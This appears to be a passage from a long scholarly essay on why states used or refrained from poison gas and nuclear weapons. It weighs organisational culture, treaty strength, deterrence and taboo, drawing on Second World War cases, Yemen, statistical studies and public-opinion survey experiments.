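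In August 1940, German bombers hit central London, apparently by mistake, and Britain raided Berlin the following night. The Royal Air Force had believed for two decades that bombing an enemy's homeland was the way to win a war. When Polish mustard gas burned German engineers at Jaslo in 1939, neither army wanted a gas war, and none followed. The gas incidents do not fit Legro's account perfectly, however. He expects a service that dislikes a weapon to avoid using an accident for propaganda, yet Germany did so after Jaslo. After the Kassel raid, German officials began preparing to retaliate before post-mortems had ruled out gas.

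### Testing culture against the strength of the rules

Three years later, in *Which Norms Matter?* (1997), Legro tested this theory against the idea that stronger norms restrain states better. He used eight cases, each a country's conduct in one of the three kinds of warfare. He first assessed each norm's prewar strength by three criteria. Specificity is how clearly a rule defines what states may and may not do. Durability is how long the rule has lasted and how well it has survived violations. Concordance is how widely governments accept it in their treaties and diplomacy.

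The rules on submarines were the strongest. Under the London Protocol of 1936, a submarine could not sink a merchant ship without first putting the passengers and crew in a place of safety, unless the ship refused to stop or resisted a search. Lifeboats counted as safe only if land or another vessel was near enough in the weather at the time. Germany had broken earlier rules on a huge scale in the First World War. But when Italian submarines secretly attacked ships during the Spanish Civil War, Britain and France organised naval patrols in 1937 and the attacks largely stopped. By 1939, nearly fifty states had accepted the rules, including all the main naval powers.

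The limits on bombing were the weakest. A commission of jurists drafted rules at The Hague in 1923 that would have confined bombing to military objectives, but governments never adopted them, and nobody could agree on what counted as a military objective in an industrial city. On the first day of the war Roosevelt appealed to the belligerents not to bomb civilians, and Britain, France and Germany promised to comply if their enemies did. The limits on gas were stronger than those on bombing, but not the strongest. The Geneva Protocol banned first use fairly clearly, but the United States and Japan had not ratified it, and Italy had broken it in Ethiopia with few consequences.

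If strong norms restrain best, the submarine rules should have held longest. Legro then used plans, regulations, exercises and memoirs to judge whether each service's culture favoured the kind of warfare in question. He compared the predictions based on norm strength and on culture with what states did.

| Kind of warfare | Strength of the norm in 1939 | Services that favoured it | Services that did not | What happened |
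|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submarine attacks on merchant ships | Strongest | German navy | British and American navies | Germany soon escalated; Britain held back at first; the United States ignored the rules from its first day at war |
| Bombing of cities | Weakest | Royal Air Force | German air force, which trained mainly to support the army | Britain moved more readily towards a bombing campaign against the enemy's homeland |
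| Gas | In between | None of the main services | British and German armies | Neither country used gas against the other |

Culture correctly predicted seven of the eight cases. The strength of the norm predicted three and a half, with half points for partial fits.

The submarine cases fit the theory best. On 3 September 1939, the day Britain entered the war, the German submarine U-30 torpedoed the liner *Athenia* without warning and killed more than a hundred people. The captain had acted against orders. Hitler did not want to provoke neutral countries, and he forbade further attacks on passenger ships. But the German navy had trained its submarine crews to attack trade, and its leaders kept asking for exceptions. They won exceptions for ships that used their radios, then for ships that sailed without lights, and later for others. By August 1940 German submarines were allowed to sink almost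 any ship without warning in a large zone around Britain.

The Royal Navy still expected battle fleets to decide a war at sea and gave submarines a minor part. Britain continued to follow the rules after the *Athenia* sank, although it believed Germany had abandoned them. In December 1939 the British submarine *Salmon* had the German liner *Bremen* within range and let it go because the captain did not consider it a lawful target. The British government did not allow its submarines to sink ships on sight until Germany invaded Norway in April 1940, and then only in waters near Scandinavia.

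The United States was the exception. Its navy also saw submarines mainly as helpers of the battle fleet, so Legro's theory predicts restraint. But within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor, Washington ordered unrestricted air and submarine warfare against Japan. Many American captains were badly prepared because they had trained to be cautious against well-defended warships, and the navy replaced a good number of them in 1942.

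### How much the test can show

Guessing each case by coin toss would get at least seven of eight right only about 3.5 per cent of the time. A score of seven would therefore be impressive if the cases were independent, but most of them come from Britain and Germany, which were watching and responding to each other. The score also depends heavily on how the cases are judged. A reader who thought that Italy's use of gas in Ethiopia had done more damage to the norm, or that the German air force was keener on bombing cities, could get a different result. Legro does assess culture from pre-war evidence, so he does not infer a service's beliefs from the behaviour they are supposed to explain.

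The enemy had some means of replying in kind with all three weapons in Legro's test, so the mere possibility of retaliation cannot easily explain why states treated them differently. But the threat was more serious in some cases than in others, which might explain part of the difference. Britain depended on imports by sea, while Germany could get much of what it needed overland, so British submarines could never do as much damage to Germany as German submarines could do to Britain. A German government weighing only the likely retaliation would have found submarine warfare more attractive than gas. The test also includes no state that could have used a condemned weapon with impunity, a case that would separate the effects of culture and deterrence much more clearly.

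Culture is hard to separate from usefulness as well. Germany had a good practical reason to build submarines, because it could not match the British surface fleet. Britain had equally practical reasons for trying to have submarines abolished in the 1920s. The American case matters more than one miss in eight suggests, because it is where culture and usefulness conflicted most clearly. Japan was an island empire that depended on imports, the American battle fleet was badly damaged, and submarines could reach Japanese shipping at once. When submarines became that useful, the navy's traditions and a rule signed only five years earlier did very little to restrain it.

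### Promises that cost little to keep

The submarine rules raise a problem for measuring the value of treaties by how often states keep them, since states may keep a treaty because it requires little of them. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, illustrate the problem with school orchestras. A school board member attends fifteen concerts in her own district, which has cut rehearsals by 75 per cent, and fifteen in a rival district that has kept funding music. The orchestras in both districts make about equally few mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras in her district may have switched to easier music.

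States also choose which treaties to sign. Several scholars of international law observed that governments usually comply with agreements even though violations are rarely punished, and concluded that punishment matters little. Downs and colleagues reply that governments may mostly sign agreements that require little of them. They define a treaty's depth as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. States can therefore comply perfectly with a very shallow treaty without changing their behavior.

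They use tariffs to show why deeper agreements need more enforcement. Two countries with tariffs of 100 per cent agree to cut them, and if one cheats, the other suspends the agreement for a time. As the agreed cut grows, the temptation to cheat rises faster than the benefit of the treaty. If future payoffs are discounted by 5 per cent a period, a two-period suspension is enough to deter cheating on a 5 per cent cut, but even a permanent one cannot deter cheating on a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

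Proponents of this view can point to several arms control agreements. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to freeze their numbers of land-based missile launchers, but the United States was building none and the Soviet Union could finish those under construction. Their 1979 treaty allowed their nuclear weapons to increase by 50 to 70 per cent. The naval limits agreed at Washington in 1922 were stricter, and governments often broke them. Two American aircraft carriers displaced nearly 36,000 tons instead of the permitted 33,000, and a Japanese cruiser exceeded its announced size by a fifth.

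Downs and colleagues admit that their measure is crude, since nobody can observe what a state would have done without a treaty. They also accept that some deep agreements have lasted with little enforcement, and that new ideas and changing prices have often done more for cooperation than punishment has. So they do not show that treaties without enforcement are useless, but they do show that a long record of compliance with a treaty, including a ban on gas, is poor evidence that the treaty changed anything.

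The Geneva Protocol required little of states when they signed it, because it let them keep their stocks and many reserved the right to retaliate. But a promise can require more as circumstances change. Germany accepted the submarine rules in 1936, when it had only a small submarine fleet and was not at war. Three years later the same rules barred its navy from using its best means of attacking Britain, and Germany broke them. Britain had, or seemed to have, a strong reason to break the gas ban in 1940, when it expected an invasion, and again in 1944, when Churchill wanted to gas German cities. It kept to the ban both times, though the invasion never came and in 1944 Churchill's planners did not think gas would help much.

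### Whether the stigma made gas useless

Price and Tannenwald accept that armies were unprepared for gas warfare, but they reject the idea that gas was simply a bad weapon. They note that experts have argued about its value for decades without agreeing, and that military staffs often assessed it favourably. The wartime record supports them. Japanese training pamphlets praised irritant gas and Dill wanted to use mustard gas on the beaches, while Churchill's planners in 1944 saw little use for gas. The disagreement makes sense if the value of gas depended heavily on where and when it was used.

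If they are right that the stigma itself kept armies from preparing for gas, Legro's army cultures may be a product of the norm, and his test underrates norms by attributing their effects to culture. But condemnation alone does not keep a service from adopting a weapon that solves its most pressing problem. The rule on submarines was stronger than the rule on gas, and the German navy still built its plans around attacking trade.

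Some norms have also developed against methods of war that remained useful. Both sides attacked water supplies in the Second World War, and a British bombing campaign against German dams killed 1,600 civilians. According to The World (2021), the political scientist Charlotte Grech-Madin finds that a taboo on such attacks developed afterwards because human rights advocates objected to them, not because they had lost their tactical value. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *What Makes a Weapon Too Horrific to Use?* similarly describes nuclear arms as among the most powerful weapons the United States has and among the hardest to use politically.

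Devereaux predicts that a much better gas would bring chemical warfare back, and German nerve agents are the closest thing to a wartime test of this. Germany's enemies had nothing like tabun and had not prepared for it, yet Germany did not use it even when it was losing the war. The low value of older gases cannot explain why Germany did not use tabun. Production problems might explain part of it, and so might Germany's mistaken belief that the Allies had nerve agents too.

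## Did restraint hold where the enemy could not retaliate?

Italy used gas in Ethiopia and Japan used it in China, against enemies that had none. Both cases fit the view that only fear of retaliation keeps armies from using gas. The hardest case for that view is the American war against Japan. The United States did not use gas, even though it had far more than Japan, had not ratified the Geneva Protocol, and had good military reasons to use it.

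### The Pacific islands

Roosevelt's statement of 8 June 1943 was the closest thing the United States had to a legal commitment. He said that "the general opinion of civilized mankind" had outlawed gas, and that Americans would "under no circumstances" use it unless an enemy did first.

The promise soon became harder to keep. In November 1943 about a thousand Americans died taking Tarawa, a small atoll in the central Pacific, from some 4,500 defenders, nearly all of whom fought to the death. Major General William Porter, the head of the army's Chemical Warfare Service, argued that gas would shorten the war and save American lives, and several newspapers agreed. Early in 1944 Allied scientists had aircraft drop mustard gas on Brook Island, off Queensland, to see how it would work against troops in jungle bunkers. They found that the gas was much more potent in tropical heat than in a European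 climate.

The marines invaded Iwo Jima in February 1945, and nearly 7,000 Americans died there. The island was close to an ideal target for gas, because some 21,000 Japanese soldiers were living in tunnels and bunkers that they could not leave, and the civilians had gone. Stanley Lovell, who ran research for the American wartime intelligence service, recalled in his memoirs that a plan to gas the island was approved at every level below Roosevelt, who rejected it. The story depends heavily on Lovell's word. Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the campaign, later said that he had not wanted the United States to be the first to break the Geneva rules, although many marines had died as a result.

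Low military value does not explain this restraint well. Gas is poorly suited to a mobile army, but the defenders of Iwo Jima could not move, and the attackers could have waited offshore for the gas to disperse. Short supply is a better explanation, since American forces in the Pacific never had enough gas at hand for a long campaign. But the United States had the largest known gas stocks of the war and could have shipped more if its leaders had wanted to use them.

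### Marshall's proposal

On 29 May 1945, in the ninth week of fighting on Okinawa, General George Marshall, the army chief of staff, raised the use of gas with Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, and his assistant John McCloy. According to McCloy's record, Marshall wanted to use it against the last pockets of Japanese resistance, which were costing many lives but had no other military importance. He said the gas did not have to be the newest or deadliest kind. Troops could saturate an area, possibly with mustard, and stand back while the defenders sickened. Marshall did not propose using gas on civilians, and he thought it no less humane than the phosphorus and flamethrowers Americans were already using. He expected public opinion to be a difficulty, but thought the government might be able to deal with it.

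Marshall took the idea to the other chiefs in June. Admiral William Leahy, the president's chief of staff, replied on 20 June by pointing to Roosevelt's promise. Leahy disliked such weapons in general. In his memoirs he wrote that he had told Roosevelt in 1944 that germ warfare would violate Christian ethics and the laws of war, and he condemned the atomic bomb for similar reasons. The proposal went no further, and President Truman apparently never had to decide on it.

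*Unthinkable and Tragic* (Dolan 2013) uses Marshall's proposal to show how a taboo can stop restraining someone who believes in it. It draws on research into protected values, which people refuse to trade for ordinary benefits. Most people are outraged if asked to sell a child or a vote, for example. The psychologist Philip Tetlock calls such an exchange a taboo trade-off. He distinguishes it from a tragic trade-off, in which two protected values conflict, as when a hospital can save only one of two patients. People find tragic trade-offs painful but are willing to think about them and choose.

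A leader who shares the taboo against gas will not consider using it when it offers only convenience. But Marshall also had a duty to his soldiers, and each week on Okinawa made it harder to honour both that duty and the taboo. Dolan infers that such a conflict can stop a taboo from restraining an individual. Whether the state then breaks the taboo may depend on how many other officials, and how much of the public, see the same conflict. On this account, Leahy mattered because he saw the choice differently from Marshall.

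The theory explains how the same war could produce both a serious proposal to use gas and a refusal, which a simple count of gas attacks would miss. It also implies, uncomfortably, that leaders are most likely to feel a duty to their own troops or citizens in a long and bloody war, which is when a prohibition is most needed.

Marshall's state of mind is harder to establish. He may never have shared the taboo, in which case he had no conflict to resolve and was only comparing gas with flamethrowers. He proposed using an old gas, and only on soldiers. Those limits suggest some moral discomfort, but they would also have made the plan easier for others to accept.

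### Could Japan really not retaliate?

Japan had little gas and few means of delivering it to Americans, but it could attack America's allies. Chinese soldiers and civilians had almost no protection against gas, and a gas war in the Pacific might have led Japan to use much more of it in China. But the harm would have fallen mostly on the Chinese. Japan had already been gassing them for years without provoking the retaliation that Roosevelt threatened in 1942, so it is doubtful that Washington would have given up a large advantage to protect them.

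British opposition was probably more important. Marshall said after the war that it had been the main obstacle, because Churchill's government feared that American use of gas in the Pacific would prompt Germany to use gas on England. If so, Germany's ability to retaliate also protected Japan. That fear can explain American restraint at Tarawa and Iwo Jima, but not after Germany surrendered on 8 May 1945.

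American restraint was real, but it was tested without a deterrent for much less time than the length of the Pacific war suggests. Germany could still retaliate for most of the war. Japan surrendered only fourteen weeks after Germany did, and for about six of those weeks there was heavy fighting on Okinawa, which was full of civilians. The invasion of Japan was planned for 1 November. Had it gone ahead and gone badly, Marshall might have raised the use of gas again with Truman, who had not himself promised to refrain from using it first.

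The case still counts against the purest version of the deterrence view. Leahy's recorded objection was that a president had given his word, not that Japan might retaliate. Washington also abandoned the submarine rules on its first day at war with Japan, although, as Morrow points out, American shipping in the Pacific was quite vulnerable to retaliation in kind. Fear of retaliation would predict that the United States would keep the submarine rules and use gas, which Japan mostly could not answer in kind. It did the reverse, although it had formally accepted the submarine rules and had never ratified the ban on gas. This fits Legro's finding that the strength of a rule on paper is a poor guide to whether states follow it, but it also suggests that gas carried some stigma that torpedoes did not.

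### Egypt in Yemen

Egypt used poison gas in Yemen, where it sent troops in 1962 to support a new republic against the royalists it had overthrown. The royalists held mountain villages and caves that were hard to attack with conventional bombs. They had no gas, no aircraft and hardly any masks. Egyptian aircraft began dropping gas bombs in 1963 and made their largest attacks in the first half of 1967, when a raid on the village of Kitaf reportedly killed more than two hundred people. Red Cross doctors who visited another village, Gahar, that May concluded that poison gas had killed people there. Egypt denied using gas. The United Nations took no action, and the attacks stopped only after Egypt lost its war with Israel in June and began to withdraw from Yemen.

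Egypt used gas in Yemen even though it had been a party to the Geneva Protocol since 1928, while the United States, which was not a party, did not use gas against Japan. The Protocol did not protect the Yemeni royalists, who were not a party to it, but if a norm against gas was strong enough to protect Japanese soldiers in 1945, it should have given Yemeni villagers some protection too.

Deterrence and military usefulness both explain Yemen well. The evidence that norms restrained Egypt is weak. Egypt denied the gas attacks, which implies that admitting them would have harmed it, and they were a small part of the bombing, but Egypt may have had little gas. Gas had also been used before on people whom other governments were unlikely to defend. According to War on the Rocks, European powers knew that Spain was using mustard gas in Morocco during the Rif War of the 1920s and stayed silent.

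### Other wars in which gas stayed unused

Price and Tannenwald argue that deterrence cannot explain why states with gas refrained from using it on enemies that had none. Korea, Algeria and Afghanistan, which are often cited as examples, all need qualifying. In Korea, the American plan of May 1953 included mustard gas, and the Soviet Union, which had its own gas, backed the Chinese and North Koreans. The historian Christophe Lafaye has used French army records to show that special units in Algeria pumped a mixture of tear gas and an arsenic compound into caves where insurgents were hiding. The mixture could kill in a confined space, though it was not mustard or nerve gas. The United States accused the Soviet Union of using chemical weapons in Afghanistan. Outside scientists disputed part of the evidence but did not settle the rest.

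Lethal gas was still rarer in these wars than it would have been if every army had used it whenever it was safe. But these wars also had the fewest outside witnesses, so in some of the cases where gas appears not to have been used, its use may simply never have been discovered.

### A statistical test of norms against deterrence

A statistical comparison of many wars might help. In 2019 the political scientists Damir Kovačević, Afrimadona and Martin Claar published such a comparison in the *Nonproliferation Review*. They examined twentieth-century wars between states, counting each country's conduct towards each enemy in each year as one observation. They took their information on gas use from a data set that Morrow built with Hyeran Jo.

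Norms and deterrents cannot be measured directly, so the researchers used factor analysis, which combines several related measurements into a score for something that presumably underlies them. For example, population, industry and military spending can be combined into a score for national power. The researchers then estimated how such scores, and measures of the norm's strength, changed the chance that a state would use gas. They found that norms explained restraint better than deterrence did among states able to make chemical weapons.

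Allison and Herzog (2019), in *Gas, Norms, and Statistics*, found serious problems with this result. The study that produced it reported 222 cases of chemical weapons use, but 222 was the number of country pairings that Morrow and Jo had checked for chemical or biological weapons, counting each side's conduct separately. Morrow and Jo found no violation in 173 of them. Only 29 met the study's own standard for use, and six of those either involved something else, such as expanding bullets or biological weapons, or lacked good evidence. The remaining 23, including 18 from the First World War, came from only four wars.

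If most gas use occurred in the first big war of the period, it is almost impossible to isolate the effect of norms, because anything that grew afterwards will look like a cause of restraint. Support for the Geneva Protocol grew after 1918, but armies also acquired more tanks and better masks. Allison and Herzog object in particular that the study did not consider whether gas had become less useful in battle. There are also too few wars to claim confidently that deterrence or gas's lack of military value explains the restraint instead. The study covered only wars between states, so it omitted Yemen. Allison and Herzog found that most chemical attacks of the past eighty years were on civilians, largely within states.

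### Morrow's study of the laws of war

Morrow's own study is broader and more careful. It covers wars between states from the Boxer Rebellion of 1900 to the Gulf War of 1991. Researchers used histories and press reports to judge how serious and how frequent each side's violations against each enemy were on nine subjects, including gas, prisoners, civilians and bombing. Morrow then sorted the results into four levels of compliance. Of 947 gradings, 41 per cent were full, 32 per cent high, 21 per cent low and 6 per cent none.

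Each side's conduct affects the other's, so a simple correlation would exaggerate how strongly states reciprocate. Morrow corrected for this by replacing the enemy's actual conduct with an estimate based on other factors. This did not change the main findings. Warring states tended to match each other's conduct, and their responses to violations were between 28 and 162 per cent stronger when both had ratified the relevant treaty. Full compliance was also somewhat more common between states that had both ratified. Ratification by one side alone made a difference only if that side was a democracy. Democracies that had not ratified had the worst record, partly because of their bombing campaigns.

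*Gaming the Laws of War*, Chilton's review of Morrow's 2014 book, gives the clearest illustration in Germany's treatment of prisoners during the Second World War. About 4 per cent of captured Western soldiers died in German camps, compared with 57 per cent of captured Soviet soldiers. Germany and the Western powers had ratified the treaties on prisoners, and the Soviet Union had not. But the Nazi government also regarded Slavs as racially inferior, and it is hard to believe that Soviet ratification would have saved most of the three million Soviet prisoners who died.

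Of the nine subjects Morrow compared, compliance was best on gas and worst on the treatment of civilians. It was generally worse where individual soldiers had more scope to break the rules on their own, which is a good reason to think that rules on centrally controlled weapons are easier to keep. However, the coding also favours gas. Morrow left countries without an air force out of the figures on bombing, but assumed that any country could have made gas and counted it as complying if nobody reported that it had used any. Some of the recorded compliance with the gas ban therefore came from countries that had no gas to use.

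Because the study assumes that every enemy could retaliate, it cannot directly answer whether restraint held against defenceless victims. Morrow did find that states with greater overall power committed slightly more violations, but this difference largely disappeared when both sides had ratified the treaty. Unilateral restraint was rare. Morrow found only seven cases in which one side broke the rules massively and the other could have retaliated but chose not to, and all of them concerned the treatment of wounded soldiers.

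American restraint towards Japan does not fit this pattern well. The United States was a powerful democracy fighting a brutal war, and it had not ratified the Protocol, so by Morrow's findings it should have been among the likelier violators. Roosevelt's promise may have served in place of ratification, since it publicly committed the country and Leahy could quote it. Morrow's theory also predicts that late in a war, the side about to win is the most tempted to break a rule, because it no longer has much to fear from retaliation. Marshall made his proposal at such a moment. Yet none of the nine serious first violations Morrow found after at least a year of war was by a side that was clearly winning.

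Chilton complains that Morrow's tests of each hypothesis are often hard to follow, and notes that the study leaves out civil wars, which have become much more common than wars between states. Morrow acknowledges that deterrence and self-restraint look alike in cases where neither side broke a rule, so better statistics on the same wars would not distinguish them.

### Evidence that could separate the explanations

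A more useful data set would include civil and colonial wars and would record who had gas, who had masks, and whether an ally of the victim could retaliate. It would also record whether commanders expected gas to help, judging from documents written at the time. If states with usable gas still rarely used it on defenceless enemies, deterrence and gas's lack of military value would both be weaker explanations for restraint. If they used it about as often as their commanders thought it would work, that would be evidence against the norm having restrained them.

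We could learn more from archives than from another count of cases. Egyptian records might show whether President Nasser limited the gas attacks in Yemen because he feared disgrace or because he was short of bombs. Soviet records on Afghanistan could settle whether commanders asked for gas and how Moscow replied. For the Pacific war, the most valuable discovery would be a paper from the summer of 1945 in which American planners concluded that neither Japan nor anyone else could punish the United States for using gas, along with their superiors' stated reasons for refusing to use it.

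## Would the taboo hold if breaking it paid? Surveys and war games

Historians can use archives to show why a few leaders held back, but they cannot rerun a war with a better weapon or a weaker enemy. Survey experiments come close by giving randomly assigned groups different versions of the same imaginary crisis and comparing their answers. If two versions differ only in how well a nuclear strike would work, any difference in support should come from that detail. Support should rise with the weapon's usefulness among people who weigh the pros and cons, but stay about the same among those who reject nuclear weapons on principle.

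### Support rises with the benefit

The best-known experiment of this kind is Press, Sagan and Valentino's *Atomic Aversion* (2013). In it, Americans read about a possible strike on an al-Qaeda affiliate, which could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. Willingness to use nuclear weapons rose steeply when they were more likely than conventional weapons to destroy the target. People who still objected seemed mainly to fear setting a precedent that might lead other states to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies. *Atomic Aversion* concludes that the public's aversion was weak and depended largely on how useful the weapons were militarily. The respondents were less like people who share a taboo than like the leaders T. V. Paul describes, who keep up a tradition because breaking it would harm their interests.

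In 2017 Sagan and Valentino published a harsher test, modelled on Truman's choice in 1945. They asked Americans to imagine a ground war with Iran, and a majority said they would back a nuclear strike that killed 2 million Iranian civilians if it saved 20,000 American soldiers.

Slovic, Peterson and colleagues (2026), in *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, used the Iranian scenario to test how support for a nuclear strike changes with the number of soldiers at risk. In autumn 2024 they divided 2,957 Americans among fourteen versions of the story. In every version, the United States was expected to win the ground war without nuclear weapons, and a strike would only end it sooner. Some versions gave no figure for the American deaths if the ground war continued, and the rest gave figures from 100 to 40,000. The strike would kill either 100,000 or 2 million civilians.

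When the story did not mention American losses, about one person in seven chose the nuclear strike. With 40,000 soldiers at risk, 50 per cent chose the strike that would kill 100,000 civilians and 36 per cent chose the one that would kill 2 million. The 36 per cent is well below what Sagan and Valentino found with half as many soldiers at risk, but the two surveys used different respondents, so the difference doesn't show that the aversion had grown.

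Such a steady rise is hard to reconcile with a taboo in the strict sense. But many respondents were not calculating very carefully. More than a fifth preferred a nuclear strike to losing just 100 soldiers, and at that level, whether the strike would kill 100,000 civilians or 2 million made little difference. Respondents also preferred a strike that cut expected losses from 8,000 to zero over one that cut them from 20,000 to 12,000, although both would save 8,000 soldiers.

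Some respondents apparently wanted to punish. Slovic and his colleagues asked about eight attitudes, including support for the death penalty and the belief that some people deserve to suffer. People who held five or more of them were almost five times as likely to choose a nuclear strike as people who held one or none. Some of the questions, such as whether to close the southern border, are at least as much about party politics as about punishment. But among people who held a medium or high number of these attitudes, Democrats and Republicans gave fairly similar answers, so party loyalty alone does not explain the pattern.

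Half the respondents still refused to use the smaller bomb with 40,000 soldiers at risk. In every version, the strike would have killed more people than it saved, so their refusal may have had little to do with nuclear weapons. Anyone who objects to killing that many civilians, whatever the weapon, would also have refused.

### American soldiers in 1944

Support rises when more soldiers' lives are at stake, and General Marshall likewise proposed using gas on Okinawa to spare his troops. The troops had a more direct interest in the question than he did. *Military Attitudes on the Chemical Weapons Taboo* (2024) analyses a declassified 1944 survey of a representative sample of enlisted American soldiers in Hawaii. Twenty-four per cent favoured using gas against Japan first and another 67 per cent favoured using it only in retaliation, so fewer than one in ten can have opposed any use of gas.

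Most of these men therefore agreed with Roosevelt's promise of June 1943, which is much closer to reciprocity than to a taboo. Still, three-quarters of them did not favour starting gas warfare, even in a total war against an enemy that had used gas in China. Principle may explain some of this reluctance, but they were also the people a Japanese gas attack would have hit.

The soldiers who had gone through tear gas in basic training, then a new practice, were less willing than the others to use chemical weapons. The study takes this as a sign that physical experience can strengthen a taboo. The training may also have deterred them by teaching them what enemy gas would feel like.

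### Chemical or nuclear: which do people reject more?

Researchers have to compare weapons to find out whether people object to a particular weapon or to killing in general. In spring 2021, Michal Smetana, Marek Vranka and Ondřej Rosendorf surveyed 2,350 Americans and Britons about an imaginary war in which North Korea had invaded the South. The American and British coalition was advancing slowly into the North with heavy losses, and its commander proposed a strike to force a surrender. Some respondents read that the strike would be an ordinary bombing campaign, others that it would be nuclear, and others that it would be chemical. They also read that air raids had already destroyed North Korea's own nuclear and chemical weapons, so it could not retaliate in kind.

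Of the respondents who passed the attention checks, 43 per cent approved of the bombing campaign, 21 per cent of the nuclear strike and 14 per cent of the chemical one. The order was the same in both countries. Varying the estimated civilian deaths between 25,000 and 160,000 made no significant difference.

This is some of the better experimental evidence that norms matter. Fear of retaliation in kind can't explain the result, since the scenario ruled it out. Nor can doubts about whether the strikes would work, since the commander expected all three kinds to succeed. People also expected the nuclear strike to kill more civilians than the gas attack, yet they disliked it less.

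Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf then asked 596 other people to compare chemical and nuclear weapons. Most thought them equally unethical, but more than twice as many associated "rogue states" with chemical weapons as with nuclear weapons. Sixty per cent associated modern, powerful countries more with nuclear weapons, and 6 per cent more with chemical weapons. This recalls Price and Tannenwald's argument that the ban on gas developed as a mark of civilised conduct. People may reject gas partly because using it would associate their country with rogue states.

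*Too brutal for war* (Allison, Herzog and Sukin, 2026) found the opposite order in a survey of 1,046 Americans in January 2023. In its scenario, Japan was in conflict with China and Russia over resources in the East China Sea, and the United States was considering an attack on a Chinese or Russian munitions factory. Each respondent saw ten pairs of possible strikes, rated each strike on a five-point scale and chose one from each pair. The strikes varied randomly in the weapon used, the country attacked, the chance of success (65 or 95 per cent) and the number of deaths ("some", "many" or "a massive amount").

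The table shows how each feature changed approval when the others stayed the same.

| Change to the strike | Effect on approval (five-point scale) |
|---|---|
| Cluster munitions instead of conventional weapons | −0.24 |
| Chemical instead of conventional weapons | −0.73 |
| Biological instead of conventional weapons | −0.76 |
| Nuclear instead of conventional weapons | −0.91 |
| Chance of success of 95 instead of 65 per cent | +0.18 |
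| "A massive amount" of deaths instead of "some" | −0.57 |

Respondents most often named casualties as very important to their decisions, and the researchers also call casualties the main influence. But switching from a conventional to a nuclear weapon lowered approval more than raising deaths from the lowest level to the highest did. Even when a nuclear strike was more likely to succeed, 76 per cent of respondents chose the non-nuclear alternative. This result is very different from that of Press, Sagan and Valentino. Allison and his colleagues suggest that people tolerate nuclear weapons less when they can see several other options.

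This comparison doesn't fully separate the weapon from the death toll, because few people will believe that a nuclear strike would kill only "some" people. The study's figures imply that nuclear strikes scored about 1.1 points below conventional ones when both killed "some" people, but about 0.7 points below when both killed "a massive amount". Part of the aversion therefore probably comes from expecting nuclear weapons to kill many people, whatever the description states. The remaining 0.7 points are better evidence of an objection to the weapon itself, although respondents may also take "a massive amount" to mean more deaths when the weapon is nuclear.

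Fear of retaliation could also explain part of the gap. The researchers doubt this because respondents expected a significant Chinese counterattack almost regardless of the weapon. About 87 per cent expected one after conventional strikes and 88 per cent after chemical ones. But the researchers did not ask how severe the counterattack would be, and a nuclear reply would be far worse than a conventional one.

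### Why the two surveys disagree

Differences in design could explain why the order of the two weapons reversed between the surveys. North Korea had no nuclear weapons left in the first scenario, while in the second China and Russia could have answered a nuclear strike with one on American cities. Respondents thinking about that danger would have had a special reason to avoid nuclear weapons. A war with North Korea may also bring "rogue states" to mind, and Allison and his colleagues point out that they did nothing to prompt that association.

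The first survey asked each person about a single strike, but the second asked people to compare strikes. Comparison makes differences of scale easier to notice, which may be why the number of deaths mattered a great deal in the second and hardly at all in the first. The follow-up to the Korean survey fits this explanation. When people compared the two weapons directly, those who saw a difference more often thought that nuclear use would be the worse breach of international law and set the more dangerous precedent.

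The timing may also have mattered. By January 2023, Russia had been making nuclear threats for months during its war in Ukraine, and the month before, 69 per cent of Americans had reported anxiety about a possible nuclear war. A new experiment could vary the enemy, the format and the wording one at a time to find out which matters.

In both surveys, however, the difference between chemical and nuclear weapons was small, at seven percentage points of approval in one and less than a fifth of a point on the five-point scale in the other. Respondents disliked both much more than conventional weapons. This is good evidence that the public puts these weapons in a separate category, but it tells us little about which carries the greater stigma.

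People can put a weapon in a separate category and still support using it. Respondents in the second survey had to choose one strike from each pair, and they chose nuclear strikes about a third of the time. Many people seem to hold a strong preference against these weapons that a large enough benefit can outweigh, which falls short of a taboo as Tannenwald defines it.

### What an imaginary war can measure

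Survey answers depend heavily on how researchers word the question and which options they offer. The MIT Press Reader's *What Public Opinion Says About the Use of Nuclear Weapons* notes that wording can affect whether the public appears strongly opposed to nuclear use. Slovic and his colleagues first offered some respondents only the strike that would kill 2 million people. When they added one that would kill 100,000, overall support for nuclear use rose among those respondents. The smaller strike looked moderate beside the larger one, so smaller weapons may make it easier to cross Schelling's line between using no nuclear weapons and using one.

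Some people probably give the answer they think they should. According to Allison and colleagues, Blair, Chu and Schwartz found that many people who said they supported the norm against chemical weapons were insincere. Insincere supporters condemn gas in public but would privately accept its use. They still help to restrain a government, because officials can only respond to the opinions they hear. But a norm that depends on them could collapse quickly if a popular leader openly called gas acceptable and these supporters discovered how many others agreed.

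Americans are also significantly more likely to call nuclear use unacceptable when an adversary is responsible than when the United States is (Schwartz 2024). Someone who thought the act itself was wrong would condemn it in either case.

The scenarios leave out much of what makes real decisions difficult. In Sagan and Valentino's survey, a nuclear strike reliably ends the war and saves the troops, which no general could promise. Respondents also answer alone and within minutes, without hearing allies object or politicians try to shape their opinion. But they feel none of the fear and anger of a real war, and those emotions might make them much more willing to use the weapon.

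The percentages are therefore poor forecasts of what the public would support in an actual crisis. The differences between versions are more informative. Support depends on military benefit, which is evidence against an unconditional taboo. The type of weapon also matters even when retaliation in kind is impossible, which counts against the view that deterrence alone explains restraint.

### Did the nuclear taboo weaken after 2022?

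Peace Research Center Prague's *Hope the Russians Love Their Children Too* summarises a survey experiment that Smetana and Michal Onderco ran on a representative sample of Russians. Approval of using nuclear weapons against NATO had not changed significantly since before the invasion of Ukraine, even though prominent Russians had called for nuclear strikes. Russia's nuclear threats during the invasion might also have made nuclear use seem more acceptable, especially to Russians. Respondents disapproved about equally whether the imagined conflict was over Crimea or over the Baltic states, which belong to NATO.

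The researchers suggest that Russians may have become both more used to the idea of nuclear use and more worried about NATO's retaliation, with the two changes cancelling each other out. If so, the norm has weakened while deterrence has strengthened, and approval could rise if the fear of retaliation faded. The explanation is plausible, but the stable total alone cannot confirm it, since approval would also have been stable if neither attitude had changed.

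Russians may also hesitate to tell a stranger what they really think about the war, and it is unclear which way this would distort the result. Officials and commentators were talking freely about nuclear strikes, so approval may not have been a dangerous answer.

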